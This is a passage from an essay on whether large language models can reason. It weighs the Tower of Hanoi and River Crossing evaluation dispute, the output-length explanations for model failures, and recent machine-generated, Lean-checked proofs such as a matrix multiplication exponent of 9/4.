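| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 41,000 | Before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | About 82,000, too many | Not tested in the revised study |

Lawsen's first version assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move, which would have reached the limit at about seven disks. The corrected version acknowledges that the failures come well before the limit and suggests that models end their answers early. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move at position 40.

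Later experiments are also evidence against the output limit as the explanation for these failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at seven or eight disks, although none of their answers was cut off.

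Nor do the failures look like a steady trickle of slips. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 1 in 40, or 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would get through the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle less than half the time:

0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46

But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so it made more mistakes per move in the larger puzzle, even near the beginning. Someone applying the same rule at every move would have no reason to do that.

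Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Client-agent pairs have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study had scored models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and argued that their conclusion stood because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

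That result seems to depend on the model, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the size used for three pairs. It could also get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

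Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are common in training data, and compare writing one to using software in an exam on integration. Reciting a known program does show little about problem solving, but so does their own test when the prompt contains the algorithm, because the model then only has to carry out a long series of moves without a mistake.

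Meyerson and colleagues later got a small model to make more than a million such moves correctly by prompting it separately for each move with the strategy and the current position, and choosing the move by vote. So models could evidently apply the rule, but not keep applying it over a long text of their own.

Marcus mentions the argument's main weakness, which is that many people also fail with eight disks. He answers that we built computers because people are unreliable at such tasks, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should not fail at them. The point about reliability is a good reason to use an ordinary program for the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't show that a model can't reason. Marcus surely doesn't think that people who lose their place at eight disks are unable to reason. The point about memory is not quite fair, because a model's parameters don't change as it works, so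 it has to keep track of the disks in its text and activations.

### Proofs of open problems

The puzzles in this dispute all had known solutions. In 2026, models began to settle open mathematical questions, which had no solution to memorise. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks for the most pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. For four points the answer is five pairs, which you get by joining two equilateral triangles along a side.

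A proof published on 24 November is an even better test of long exact argument. It concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method takes about 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications. Mathematicians had long asked how far the exponent could fall below 3, and the standard conjecture was that it could come as close to 2 as one liked. OpenAI's 111-page, machine-generated paper proves that the limit is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes. Ignoring constant factors, this gives

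10,000^2.25 = 1,000,000,000

multiplications, ten times as many as an exponent of 2 would allow. To prove this, it isn't enough to find a fast method. One also has to show that no method, including those nobody has thought of, can do better.

The exponent also has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the site rebuilt all 592 modules of this proof and ran two separate checkers, both of which accepted it. Checking a Lean proof is a strict symbolic procedure, so the finished argument has a kind of exactness that a bracket string of a few dozen symbols could not test.

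The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only produce the most familiar answer. Most of what people had written about the problem pointed to the familiar answer, 2, but the system arrived at the unexpected answer and proved it.

It is also hard to treat failure at counting as a sign of how well models reason in general. In Dai and Fan's tests, the typical model of 2026 could count only about 20 letters further than the typical model of 2023. Over the same period, models went from struggling with school arithmetic to proving new theorems. The tests didn't include the model that proved these theorems, but if reasoning depended on being able to count when answering directly, the two abilities should have improved together.

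Still, the proof comes from a system with written steps and a checker, and both matter a great deal. Suppose that a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time (an invented figure). Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

which is effectively zero. If a checker rejects every wrong step at once and the model tries again, it needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 attempts per step, or about 1,100 in total. A very unreliable writer can produce a flawless proof this way. People can help with selection as well. For its submissions to First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, OpenAI had one model exchange drafts with ChatGPT for verification, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts.

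Lean does the testing, as Floridi and colleagues could say they would expect, but it only accepts or rejects each step. It does not separate the valid steps that lead toward the theorem from the endlessly many that lead nowhere. Something else has to choose the useful steps, and in these proofs that was mostly the model.

We know much less about how it chooses. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses another OpenAI proof, about how quickly the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows. The proof starts where one of his own papers stopped. He thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably know, collectively, the techniques it uses. This fits the extrapolation account, although much human mathematics would fit it equally well. He also found OpenAI's document presenting the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".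 The document goes from the problem statement to the key idea by a leap of intuition, then gives the calculations that show the idea works.

That leap is the part of the proof most like Holmes thinking of the sprinkler, but the proofs don't show what happened inside the model when it made the leap. If a page takes about 700 tokens, the 111 pages on matrix multiplication alone took nearly 78,000 forward passes, not counting drafts. Each pass still had a fixed number of layers, and nothing in the finished proof implies that a single pass could track five cups through a thousand swaps. Each pass might only have recognised a promising next step, while the text and the checker kept the proof exact. Or some passes might have carried out exact procedures, as the small transformers did when they combined swaps in pairs. To find out, someone would have to trace a model's activations while it writes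 a proof, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59.
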